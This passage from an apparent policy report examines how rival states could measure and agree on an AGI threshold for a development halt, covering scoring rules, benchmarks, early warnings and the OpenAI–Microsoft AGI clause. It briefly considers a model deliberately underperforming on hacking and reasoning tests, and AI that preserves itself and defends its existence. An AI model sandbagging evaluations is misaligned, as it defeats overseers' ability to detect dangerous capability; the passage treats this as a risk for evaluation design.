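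Averaging more runs can make a dispute worse if the evaluators use different harnesses. The two harnesses for Claude Opus 4.5 differed by 9.5 points on SWE-bench Pro. With the same gap, a model might have a true score of 95 on one harness and 85.5 on the other. If the threshold is 90 and each score has an error of 3 points, the evaluators disagree about 89% of the time on whether the model reached it. If each averages nine runs, the error drops to 1 point and they disagree practically every time. Each evaluator then has more reason to think the other is cheating, because its own result is precise.

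Evaluators can also agree on a wrong score. If they draw 100 questions at random from a large pool, sampling alone gives a true score of 88% a standard error of about √(0.88 × 0.12/100), or 3 percentage points. Two evaluators who use the same 100 questions share this error, so their scores will agree more often without being more accurate.

### What the frameworks conclude about the same system

Evaluators disagree more when they use different frameworks. On 10 September 2026 the AGI Society, a research association, responded to the claims by Jensen Huang and Greg Brockman by comparing GPT-6 Astra's public results with tests of general intelligence that researchers had proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game. The Society noted that neither man had named a definition of AGI, a test or a threshold, and stated, "There is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI."

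Many of the proposed tests had no direct result for Astra. In its table, the Society cites evidence from earlier GPT models for both the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, in which a system must create something its designers cannot account for. The Society also points out that OpenAI credited a proposed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion to a more capable internal model, and that Astra only helped to check the proof. A treaty evaluator would likewise have to assess each of a company's models separately, since abilities spread across several models do not show that any one of them has reached the cutoff.

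One test in the comparison has a definite pass mark. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who is sceptical of current AI, and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed ten varied tasks and treated success on eight as strong evidence of generality. According to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, Marcus thinks Astra meets one or two of the ten criteria. That is well short of eight, but Marcus co-wrote the test and is a prominent critic of Huang's claim.

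ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. On its test, Astra with the Provider Adapter used fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize still does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and goals and the real world is more open-ended. The computer scientist Toby Walsh told Information Age that the test measures only one part of AGI and that there will probably never be a single test for all of it.

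Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, rated definitions of AGI on five criteria. A definition should have a test whose outcome competent parties would agree on, require breadth across domains, state whether a system must act autonomously, specify what the system is compared with, and keep the same meaning over time. He then applied the definitions to the simplified claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks.

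| Type of definition | Agreed test | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability | Is the claim true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than people at chosen tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low | Yes, if the tasks are broad enough |
| Economic value (OpenAI's charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Undecided without evidence on jobs |
| Levels of AGI | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial | No, only Emerging AGI |
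| CHC-based definition | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |
| Efficient learning (ARC-AGI) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |
| No single definition possible | Low | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated | Refuses a yes-or-no answer |

The table shows how much depends on the definition. The claim uses the "well-educated adult" from the CHC-based definition but omits the requirement to match that adult in every domain. Aguilera Briones concludes that nobody can settle whether the claim is true until its supporters specify the tasks, the comparison group and the rule for certifying success.

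He chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and did all the scoring himself, and he acknowledges that nobody has tested whether a second rater would agree. His high mark for the CHC-based definition's test looks generous, since the paper proposing it accepts that graders may reach different totals. His evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, when the best competition entry solved 24% of the private puzzles in ARC-AGI-2. Astra's results on the newer ARC-AGI-3 have made that evidence out of date, and the answer in that row would now depend on the harness and on whether a high score is enough.

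The frameworks give no clear answer for GPT-6 Astra. Neither the Levels of AGI nor the CHC-based definition appears to have an official rating for it, and the people who have judged it used different tests or none. States could avoid much of this dispute by naming one framework in advance, but they would still have to trust whoever controls it. Aguilera Briones therefore asks who wrote each definition, who profits from the verdict, who certifies the result, whether anyone can appeal, and who may change the rules. Google DeepMind wrote the Levels of AGI, and a halt would stop its own training runs.

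### Item response theory and demand scales

Some of the proposed remedies would make scores from different questions comparable. One is item response theory, the method that *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* suggests for combining tasks, which puts difficulty and ability on the same scale. In a common version, the probability of a correct answer is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. Suppose a is 1 for every question and a model has an ability of 1. It answers 73% of questions correctly if their difficulty is 0, but only 50% if their difficulty is 1. Two evaluators who used these question sets would report raw scores 23 points apart. Once they allowed for difficulty, both would estimate an ability of about 1.

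The method also shows where a test is imprecise. When a is 1, the standard error of the ability estimate is 1/√(nP(1 − P)) for n equally difficult questions. With 100 questions, the standard error is 0.2 if the model answers half of them correctly and 0.46 if it answers 95% correctly. If a model answers nearly every question correctly, the test therefore gives only a rough estimate of how far above the cutoff the model is.

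*tinyBenchmarks* (Felipe Maia Polo and colleagues, 2024) showed that item response theory can shorten AI tests. It used 100 well-chosen questions to estimate models' scores on the MMLU exam, which has about 14,000, to within about 2 points on average. That is accurate enough to track progress but could still put a model on the wrong side of a cutoff. The method also assumes that a question's difficulty is similar for every model, and it can't correct for a poor test harness or a model that fails deliberately.

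Demand scales rate test questions without using test-takers' results. Lexin Zhou, Lorenzo Pacchiardi and colleagues introduced 18 of these scales in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). Each scale starts at 0 and rates how much of one thing a question requires, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of a subject. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds about half the time. The researchers had GPT-4o rate about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks and tested 15 language models on them.

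The ratings helped to predict which new questions a model would answer correctly, with an accuracy of about 88% for models such as GPT-4o. They also showed that some benchmarks measure something other than what they are named for. One test of logical reasoning also required a good deal of specialised knowledge. The evidence for this approach is stronger than for most remedies, because the researchers checked the predictions against results. Under a treaty, two states could use different questions and compare the results on common scales. But an American model assigned the ratings, and a Chinese evaluator might prefer a Chinese one. The two states would then have to show that the two models' ratings match, especially for questions near the cutoff.

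### Sealed questions and joint testing

Sealed test sets directly address leaks, and new questions can expose memorisation. In a 2024 study, Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote about 1,000 school arithmetic problems to match GSM8k, a popular public test, and some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems. Most of the leading models showed little difference, so the method can also show that a model's score doesn't depend on memorisation.

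Test questions are hard to keep secret because, when a model runs on its developer's servers, the evaluator has to send the questions there. ARC Prize therefore calls the set it uses for commercial models "semi-private". Secrecy also means fewer people can look for mistakes, and FrontierMath, whose problems are mostly secret, had many. Rival states could each write half of the questions and publish a cryptographic hash of them, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The hashes would prove that neither side had changed its questions after seeing the results, but not that the questions were fair.

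National AI institutes have begun to test models together through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which launched in November 2024 and has run several joint exercises. In one, members tested two models in ten languages. Another, in 2025, tested AI agents and covered fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyberattacks. Its participants concentrated on problems of method rather than on the models' scores. Such exercises are useful preparation because they reveal differences in settings and translation before any decision depends on the results.

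The exercises have not shown that rival states would agree. The members were mostly friendly governments, China was not among the founders, and no result could halt anyone's research. A more relevant trial would give an American and a Chinese institute the same openly available model, the same sealed questions and a written protocol, and have each submit its score before seeing the other's. If the scores fell on opposite sides of a mock cutoff, the institutes could swap test harnesses and repeat the test to find out why.

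## Where to set the cutoff and whether it would trigger in time

Evaluators need a shared rule for combining a system's ten domain scores into one verdict. Without one, they could agree on every score and still disagree about whether the system had reached the cutoff. For a system as uneven as GPT-5, the choice of rule can change the result from 57% to zero.

### Average, geometric mean and weakest domain

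Under the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) definition of AGI, GPT-5 earns 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30 percent of the available points in the ten domains. Hendrycks and colleagues report the average of these scores, 57%, as its AGI score, so a gain of ten percentage points in any one domain would raise the AGI score by one point.

A geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. GPT-5's zero for long-term memory storage makes the whole product zero, so its geometric mean is 0. If it scored just 5% for memory storage and nothing else changed, the result would be

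(90 × 100 × 100 × 70 × 40 × 5 × 40 × 40 × 60 × 30)^(1/10) ≈ 45

The average would rise only from 57% to 57.5%, so the first small gain in memory would raise the geometric mean far more than the average.

The strictest rule requires every domain to reach the cutoff, so the weakest domain determines whether the rule is met. Aguilera Briones reads the CHC definition this way. All three rules agree at a cutoff of 100%, but they differ at any lower cutoff, and states that wanted to stop before AGI would set a lower one.

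The two stricter rules also depend on how psychologists divide abilities into domains. Jolakoski and colleagues reproduce an earlier list of 16 broad abilities in which long-term storage and retrieval are a single ability. If Hendrycks and colleagues had kept them together, GPT-5 would have earned 4 of 20 points, or 20%, for memory. With the same answers, its geometric mean across nine equally weighted domains would be 54% rather than 0%, while its average would rise only from 57% to 61%.

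### The coherence-based measure

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an average lets strength in one domain make up for a complete lack of ability in another. Fourati argues that people's abilities depend on one another and that a machine is similarly limited by its weakest part. But a rule based only on the weakest domain ignores progress everywhere else. Fourati's solution is to average a series of means, ranging from lenient to strict.

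For domain scores s₁ to sₙ, each mean is

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ)/n)^(1/p)

The number p sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which is stricter still. A system that scored 100 in one domain and 25 in another would get 62.5, 50 and 40 respectively. The coherence-based measure is the average height of this curve between −1 and 1:

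C = ½ ∫ M(p) dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

GPT-4 scores 7% on this measure and GPT-5 scores 24%. Fourati used an earlier set of GPT-5's domain scores, which averaged 58%.

A zero score would reduce some of these means to zero, so Fourati replaces it with 0.000001. GPT-5's geometric mean depends on the scale used for this floor. Fourati reports 16, which fits a floor of one millionth of full marks. If the floor were 0.000001 on a 100-point scale, as the main formula implies, the mean would be about 10. No test result could settle which floor is right. The overall coherence measure would differ by less than a point between the two floors.

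The table applies each rule to GPT-5's current scores and to three invented profiles. Fourati used the 30% case to imagine a successor to GPT-5. The geometric means have no floor.

| Profile | Average | Coherence measure | Geometric mean | Weakest domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 as scored | 57 | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 with 5% for memory storage | 57.5 | 44 | 45 | 5 |
| GPT-5 with 30% for memory storage | 60 | 54 | 54 | 30 |
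| Full marks in nine domains, none for memory storage | 90 | 38 | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows a problem with using the measure as a trigger. A system with full marks in nine domains would be far more capable than GPT-5, but it would score lower than a GPT-5 with a slight ability to remember. If any domain is at zero, the means are close to zero for nearly all negative values of p, so half the range adds almost nothing to the score. The highest possible score is about 38%, so a cutoff of 50% could never trigger a halt for a system without long-term memory, however capable it was in other domains.

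Fourati supports the measure by comparing it with other difficult tests. GPT-5's 24% is close to the 18% that its Pro version scored on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and GPT-4's 7% is close to its 6% on a set of hard reasoning questions called BIG-Bench Extra Hard. This is weak evidence, because each model is compared on only one test, the test differs between models, and two tests can give similar percentages without measuring the same thing.

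The choice of tests may matter more than the formula. Fourati also applied the measure to 17 public benchmarks, and Gemini 3 Pro, which came out three months after GPT-5, scored 67%. None of those benchmarks tests whether a model remembers anything between sessions. A state that wanted to avoid a halt could therefore accept a strict formula and argue about which tests to include.

### Numeric gates for each ability

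Negotiators could also set a minimum for each ability instead of a total score. Chojecki (2025) proposes such minimums, or gates, in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, which rates a system from 0 to 1 on ten axes. A score of 0 usually corresponds to a well-tuned language model working alone, and 1 to a reference target such as a team of experts.

| Axis | What it measures | Self-improving AI | "Baby AGI" | Full AGI |
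|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Actions taken without interruption | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Generality | Share of task families handled well | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Planning | Length of the plans it completes | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Memory | Retention and recall over days | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Tool use | Success with tools that keep changing | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Self-revision | Gains from changes it makes to itself | Above 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
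| Coordination | Gains from working as a team of agents | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| World model | Accuracy of its stated probabilities | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Economic throughput | Good-quality tasks for the money spent | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The tenth axis, physical action, is optional. To count as self-improving, a system must also keep at least 80% of its overall score for seven days without human repairs while the software around it changes. To count as a baby AGI, it must also find and install a new tool, and its performance must fall back when the evaluators remove the tool.

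Chojecki combines the axes with a weighted geometric mean and proposes a further penalty for uneven systems, which multiplies the result by the square root of the lowest score divided by the median score. If GPT-5 is given 5% for memory storage, the penalty would cut its geometric mean from 45 to 14.

Nobody could use these gates yet, because Chojecki leaves the tests to later papers. Chojecki also scores no real system, so the numbers are defaults rather than findings. Some of them also need redrafting. One rule requires at least 85% of the facts a system retrieves to be correct and no more than 5% to be wrong. Every retrieved fact is either correct or wrong, so the 5% limit makes the 85% minimum redundant.

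The ends of each axis could cause a more serious dispute. Chojecki would publish them and keep them fixed for a set period. Suppose a system scores 70 on a planning test, where the bottom of the axis is a current language model's score of 40 and the top is an expert team's score of 90. The system's rating is (70 − 40)/(90 − 40) = 0.6. If the evaluators later replace the language model with a better one that scores 60, the same system's rating drops to 0.33. Each such update would make a halt less likely.

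Cost is also an awkward condition for a halt. A system that matched experts at everything but was too expensive to pass the economic throughput gate would not count as full AGI, even though a government could afford to run it.

*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (Chojecki, 2025) makes the gates stricter by rating each family of abilities on its worst test. A system must reach the required score in every family, and keep it when evaluators vary the tests. The paper gives the thresholds only as symbols, not numbers. Using the worst result prevents developers who want high scores from picking favourable tests. Under a halt criterion, however, it helps those who want low scores, because an extra test can lower a system's rating but never raise it. If a system had an independent 98% chance of passing each test, it would pass all 50 tests in ten families of five only about 36% of the time. A government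 that wanted to keep training could therefore propose more tests.

### Halts that come too soon or not at all

A cutoff based on an average score can trigger a halt even when the system lacks a basic faculty. For example, a system that scored 90% with no long-term memory storage would exceed a cutoff of 85%. That halt would come too soon if the aim is to stop at AGI, but it might not if the aim is to prevent harm, since a system could plan and carry out a cyberattack in one session without remembering it the next day.

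The every-domain rule has the opposite flaw, because one weak faculty can postpone the halt indefinitely, even if nobody cheats. GPT-5 earned no points for keeping a rhythm or judging simple patterns in music. A company that sells programming tools has little reason to work on either skill and, under a treaty, would have a reason not to. If long-term memory were an added module, a developer could also leave it out of the version it submitted for testing and put it back afterwards.

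The every-domain rule is harder to exploit if it covers only faculties that developers need for their products. A developer who neglected memory would lose customers to one who did not, because an assistant that forgets its user's instructions every night is worth less, whereas neglecting musical judgement would lose almost none. Chojecki's 2025 scale moves in this direction with a "cognitive core" of six faculties: knowledge, literacy, reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage and long-term memory retrieval. The core leaves out rhythm, voice and reaction time.

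Negotiators could also allow a fixed number of weaknesses, as Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage did when they asked for success on eight tasks out of ten. If a treaty ignored each system's lowest domain and set a cutoff of 95% for the average of the other nine, the system with full marks everywhere except memory would average 100% and trigger a halt. A developer could avoid this by leaving a second domain at zero, which would bring the average down to 89%. Ignoring the lowest two domains would catch that developer, but not one willing to neglect three. A rule that ignores more domains forces developers to accept a worse product to evade it, but it also stops more systems that are far from general.

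### Whether dangerous abilities come before AGI

All these rules assume that the danger grows with general ability, but Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of "strategically relevant AI" that "can arrive before or after AGI". One could design and produce new pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Another could plan and carry out complex cyberattacks on power grids, banks or defence networks. A third could keep itself running indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its own existence. They also describe "recursive AI", which could do all AI research without people and build much more advanced systems.

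In September 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cyber capability, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework for grading dangerous abilities. Under the 2025 version, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal. This is close to the cyberwarfare AI that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, although they specify attacks on critical infrastructure.

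Few of the AGI scales would have registered a crossing by then.

| Scale | Possible cutoff | Situation in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI | Competent AGI | No official rating of Astra; Google DeepMind's researchers still considered current models not general enough |
| CHC-based AGI score | 100% | No published score for any model after GPT-5 |
| CHC-based AGI score | 60% | Probably crossed, if anyone had tested Astra |
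| Google DeepMind's ten faculties | Median in all ten | No published profile of any real system |
| Chojecki's scale | Full AGI | No real system scored |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 90% | Crossed with the Provider Adapter harness (99.9%) but not with the Standard one (62.7%) |

The 60% entry is an inference. GPT-5 was three points short of 60%, and it lost three points on finding the rule behind a set of examples and adapting when rules change. A model that can learn unfamiliar games without instructions could probably earn those points. But a treaty with a 60% cutoff would have come close to stopping development at GPT-5, a year before the Critical rating.

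Astra could have gained most of its hacking ability without raising its AGI score at all. None of the domains includes programming or computer security, and GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics, reading and writing. Aguilera Briones adds that the definition does not specify whether responding to prompts is enough. A model that only answers questions could therefore score the same as one that works alone for days, though the second would be much more useful to an attacker.

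This is evidence that one dangerous ability can come before AGI, at least as Google DeepMind uses the term. Morris and colleagues expected extreme risks mainly from Exceptional AGI upwards, two levels above Competent. However, OpenAI made the rating itself, and the rating measures capability rather than harm. It also covers only cyberattacks, so it doesn't show whether a system that could design a pandemic will come before AGI. Some of the other dangers on the list may well come later. An AI that does all of AI research needs to plan, remember, write and learn from failed experiments, so it may need to be nearly general. A halt at AGI could therefore come too late for cyberattacks but in time to prevent fully automated AI research.

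### A general measure as a backstop

Supporters of a general cutoff can accept all this evidence and still argue, with good reason, that tests for specific dangers find only the dangers somebody has thought of. An evaluator who checks whether a model helps with pathogens and cyberattacks will not discover a third way of causing mass harm that nobody has imagined. A system with broad abilities is more likely to find such a way, which is a reason for caution even when it passes every danger test. On this view, states should halt development when a model fails a danger test or reaches a general cutoff, whichever comes first.

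Suppose danger tests catch 80 out of 100 dangerous systems in time, and a general measure catches half of the other 20. Using both reduces the number missed from 20 to 10, but it also causes more false alarms. If each measure wrongly flags 5 of every 100 harmless systems, and they seldom flag the same ones, using both will halt development of nearly 10 of every 100 harmless systems.

The argument is strongest if abilities rise together. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 studies which found that many abilities of AI systems correlate strongly with the computing power used to train them. If an unknown dangerous ability follows the same pattern, a high general score gives some warning of it. But individual models can be exceptions. A company could train a model mainly on biological data and make it dangerous despite a low general score, much as AlphaFold became superhuman at a single task.

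The two measures can also fail together. A model that deliberately did badly on hacking tests could do the same on reasoning tests, and a developer who removed tools before one test could remove them before the other. In the example above, the general measure would then catch fewer than half of the 20 systems that the danger tests missed.

Another difficulty is that nobody can say where to put a cutoff for an unknown danger. The parties could choose a level at which they had no evidence of serious harm and add a margin, but the choice would rest on judgement. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* supports a modest role for general scores. It says that cognitive tests cannot replace testing a system on the work it will actually do, but that they complement such testing because they can help explain why a system fails. A backstop used in this way would add to the danger tests and never overrule a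 failed one.

A general measure may also be easier for rivals to share. To compare results on pathogens or cyberweapons, two governments would have to show each other questions that contain dangerous knowledge. They could exchange questions about memory and attention with much less risk. States might therefore agree on a general cutoff sooner than on a test for a particular weapon, even though they worry more about the weapon.

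### A lower cutoff as early warning

A treaty could set a lower cutoff with a milder consequence, such as more frequent tests, notice to the other party or access for inspectors. False alarms would then do little harm, so the parties could accept a rule that is easy to trigger. An average score would be enough for this lower cutoff, since a system that is strong in nine domains should be examined more closely even if it has no memory. The parties could keep a stricter rule for the halt.

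The right gap between the two cutoffs depends on how fast systems improve. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which GPT-5 scores 150. The table shows the models that set new records between August 2025 and June 2026.

| Model | Release | Index | Gain over the last record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.00 | |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.29 | 0.29 |
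| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.06 | 2.77 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 155.07 | 2.01 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 156.22 | 1.15 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 158.55 | 2.33 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.71 | 3.16 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.48 | 0.77 |

The record score rose by about 12.5 points in ten months and never by more than 3.2 at once. At that pace, a warning set 5 points below the halt threshold would give the parties about four months. But Epoch AI's uncertainty range for GPT-5.5 Pro is about 159 to 165, so one evaluator might report a warning when another reported a halt. A gap of 10 points would exceed that range and give about eight months, which is little time for a negotiation but probably enough to send inspectors and repeat a test.

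The index has no point that marks human ability or a particular danger, so states would need some other reason for choosing a cutoff. It also dates each model by its release. A laboratory may have been using the model for months by then, which would leave much less warning.

Equal gaps are less suitable on a scale with a ceiling, because the last few points are usually the hardest to gain. Chojecki (2025) suggests spacing the steps according to the distance left to a perfect score. In one version, each step divides that distance by about 2.7, so the steps after 0.50 are 0.82 and 0.93. A treaty could place its warnings at these points, which get closer together near the ceiling.

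The same scale can also provide a warning based on the rate of self-improvement. Chojecki defines a self-improvement coefficient as the gain in the overall score for each unit of resources, such as computing time or money, that a system uses to improve itself. If a system spent $2 million rewriting its own software and raised its score from 0.60 to 0.66, the coefficient would be 0.03 per million dollars. A rising coefficient could alert the parties while the score was still well below the cutoff. Chojecki does not set a threshold for the coefficient, so evaluators would have to choose one. They would also need the developer's spending records, which are easier to falsify than a test result.

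### Several levels in one training run

An early warning fails if one model passes both cutoffs before anyone tests it. Scores on a single test can rise quickly enough for this to happen. Harvey (2026) reported in *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* that the leading models all scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when it came out in March 2026. With the Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, and by September GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7%. OpenAI would have passed warnings at 10%, 30% and 50% between those two models. An index that combines many tests is steadier, because a sudden gain on one test moves the total only slightly.

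A system can also skip a level on the Levels of AGI without a large gain in ability. Suppose the benchmark has 100 tasks and a pass mark of 60%. A system beats the median skilled adult (the standard for Competent) on 58 tasks and the 90th percentile (the standard for Expert) on 52, so it is still at Emerging. Its successor gains eight tasks at each standard, reaching 66 and 60, and so meets the pass mark for both levels. A halt set at Competent would then trigger only when the system was already Expert. Uneven systems are especially prone to this because they either fail or do very well on many tasks, so their counts at neighbouring levels are similar.

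Chojecki's theorem about such jumps states that a baby AGI will reach full AGI and then superintelligence after using a finite amount of resources. The proof assumes that the system's rate of self-improvement keeps rising towards its limit, and that every ability below its threshold grows at or above some fixed minimum rate. The conclusion follows almost immediately from these assumptions, which a sceptic would dispute. "Finite" could also mean a week or a century, so a treaty office cannot use the theorem to decide how often to test.

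Evaluators could shorten the gap by testing saved copies of a model while its training continues. But an unfinished model may score lower than the finished one for reasons that have little to do with underlying ability, because developers often teach a model to use tools and follow instructions near the end of training. Low scores during training would therefore be only partly reassuring.

A model can cross a cutoff after its training has ended. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games nearly tripled when OpenAI changed the harness, with no further training. If the cutoff had been between the two scores, the model would have scored below it on the official test and above it weeks later, on the same computers. A rule requiring developers to test each new model would miss this unless it also required them to report changes to the harness and resubmit the model.

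## Contracts, standards and laws that grade general ability

For seven years, Microsoft's right to use OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had built an AGI. Regulators have attached legal duties to levels of driving automation and to the "generality" of an AI model. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly wealthy countries, has published scales of AI ability. In each case, someone had to decide how to grade a system, often while a company had money at stake.

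### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the wording from that announcement onward. Under the clause, Microsoft's commercial rights would end if OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's charter defined AGI by how well it performed most economically valuable work, and in November 2023 VentureBeat reported that OpenAI's six-member board would decide when the company had reached AGI.

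That arrangement let OpenAI decide whether it had achieved AGI, even though it stood to gain from saying yes. According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely, and observers saw the clause as a way for OpenAI to press for better terms. The definition gave Microsoft little basis for disputing a declaration. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* asks whether anyone could measure the performance it required before companies had deployed the system, and how to value jobs whose economic worth is hard to define.

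In December 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft had added a profit threshold for AGI. AGI would exist only when OpenAI had systems able to earn the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. Accounts differ on whether the systems must actually earn that money. The summary that Willison quotes refers to systems with "the ability to generate" the profits, whereas The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes systems that need to generate them. Accountants can add up past profits, but judging an ability to earn $100 billion requires a forecast, and the two companies could have hired experts to defend very different ones. At the time, OpenAI was losing money and expected no annual profit until 2029.

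The companies replaced OpenAI's sole judgement with an outside check in October 2025 and dropped the clause six months later.

| Agreement | Who decided that AGI existed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 2025 | OpenAI's board | Microsoft's licence did not extend to AGI |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declared it and an independent expert panel verified it | OpenAI stopped sharing revenue, and Microsoft lost its exclusive rights and its access to confidential research methods |
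| April 2026 | Nobody | Nothing |

Under the October agreement, as OpenAI (2025) described it, Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032 even if the panel verified AGI. Its rights to research methods would end by 2030 whatever the panel decided. These dates limited how much either company could lose from an unfavorable decision.

OpenAI's announcement gave the panel the power to verify a declaration of AGI but did not mention any power to act without one. Verification protected Microsoft from a false claim of AGI. A halt treaty needs to guard against states falsely denying that they have AGI, and if it copied the 2025 procedure, the state with the most advanced model could avoid a verdict by never making a declaration.

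Outsiders could not have predicted how the panel would rule. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* reports that the companies had not named the panel's members, published its criteria or said what they meant by AGI. In a joint statement with Microsoft in February 2026, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged, but disclosed neither. It is therefore unclear whether the $100 billion condition was still in force.

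The heads of the two companies disagreed in public. Sam Altman said on a podcast in late 2025 that "we built AGI" and that people had barely noticed, according to Reuters. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, dismissed claims of AGI as "senseless benchmark hacking" and preferred 10% world economic growth as the benchmark. A few months before the podcast, Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term", The Decoder reports.

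In April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue until 2030 at the same percentage, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", but with a cap on the total. Microsoft kept its licence until 2032, but the licence was no longer exclusive. "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty," a person familiar with Microsoft's position said in The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026), adding that the company no longer had to fear the AGI clause.

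This is good evidence that a sophisticated party will make concessions to remove a vague trigger. It is weaker evidence that the clause could not have worked, since nobody invoked it and the panel never ruled. According to The Decoder, the companies also had a more immediate reason to renegotiate, because Microsoft thought OpenAI's plan to sell products through Amazon might break their contract. Five months after the renegotiation, OpenAI's president said that the AGI era had begun. If the October agreement had still applied, a formal declaration to that effect could have ended payments worth about 20% of OpenAI's revenue.

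Part of the October agreement limited development itself. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to pursue AGI before OpenAI had declared it, Microsoft's models would be subject to thresholds on computing power, which the companies could measure before AGI existed.

Reuters compares the clause with contracts in other industries. A catastrophe bond pays an insurer or a government after a disaster, using money that investors put up in advance. After a 2008 hurricane, a reinsurer and its bondholders spent five years in court over what a bond covered. Issuers have since moved towards triggers that anyone can observe, such as the wind speed at a named place. Similarly, the buyer of a biotech company may promise an extra payment if the US Food and Drug Administration approves a drug by a certain date.

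An observable trigger can still miss the event it is meant to detect. Hurricane Beryl damaged Jamaica in July 2024, but the country's catastrophe bond paid nothing because the storm's air pressure had not fallen far enough. When Hurricane Melissa struck in October 2025, the pressure fell below the limit and the bond paid its full $150 million. Jamaica had no grounds to dispute either result. Under an AI treaty with an equally clear trigger, a government could face a dangerous system that did not meet the agreed condition, just as Beryl did not meet the bond's.

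### Driving levels that manufacturers assign themselves

SAE International, an association of engineers, published its levels of driving automation in 2014 as standard J3016. These levels were the model for the Levels of AGI.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief help, such as emergency braking | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does everything else |
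| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Supervises constantly |
| 3 | Drives by itself in certain conditions | Takes over when the system requests it |
| 4 | Drives by itself in certain conditions and stops safely if something fails | Nothing while the system is driving |
| 5 | Drives anywhere a person could | Nothing |

Although the two scales are numbered similarly, the driving levels describe how a person and a machine divide the work and don't measure how well the machine does its share. A Level 4 shuttle may be able to drive only on one quiet street, while a Level 2 car can steer itself across a continent under supervision. The driving levels are closer to the separate scale of autonomy in Morris and colleagues' paper.

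American regulators soon attached duties to the levels. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration replaced its own scale with SAE's in 2016. Since 2021 it has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, with broader duties for Levels 3 to 5 than for Level 2. California requires a permit to test vehicles at Level 3 or above on public roads, and permit holders must report how often a person had to take over from the system.

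Under J3016, a feature's level reflects what its manufacturer designed it to do. According to the standard, no set of tests can conclusively establish that level. An engineer could watch a car drive for a month without learning whether the company intended the driver to supervise it. Defining levels by intent makes sense for a vocabulary, but it gives companies an easy way to avoid legal duties tied to the level.

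In December 2016, Uber began testing self-driving cars in San Francisco without a permit. It argued that the permit rule did not apply because its cars still needed a person to monitor them. California's Department of Motor Vehicles disagreed and revoked the registrations of 16 cars. California could settle the dispute because it controlled access to its roads, but Uber moved its cars to Arizona, which did not require a permit, and continued testing there.

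Tesla had more success with a similar argument. In 2020 and 2021 the company told the same department that its system for driving on city streets was Level 2, so it needed no test permit and did not have to report when drivers took over. It sold the system as "Full Self-Driving". In January 2022 the department told a state senator that it was reconsidering the classification after seeing videos of dangerous use. In December 2025 it adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's marketing had misled buyers, but that ruling was not about the level Tesla had reported to the state.

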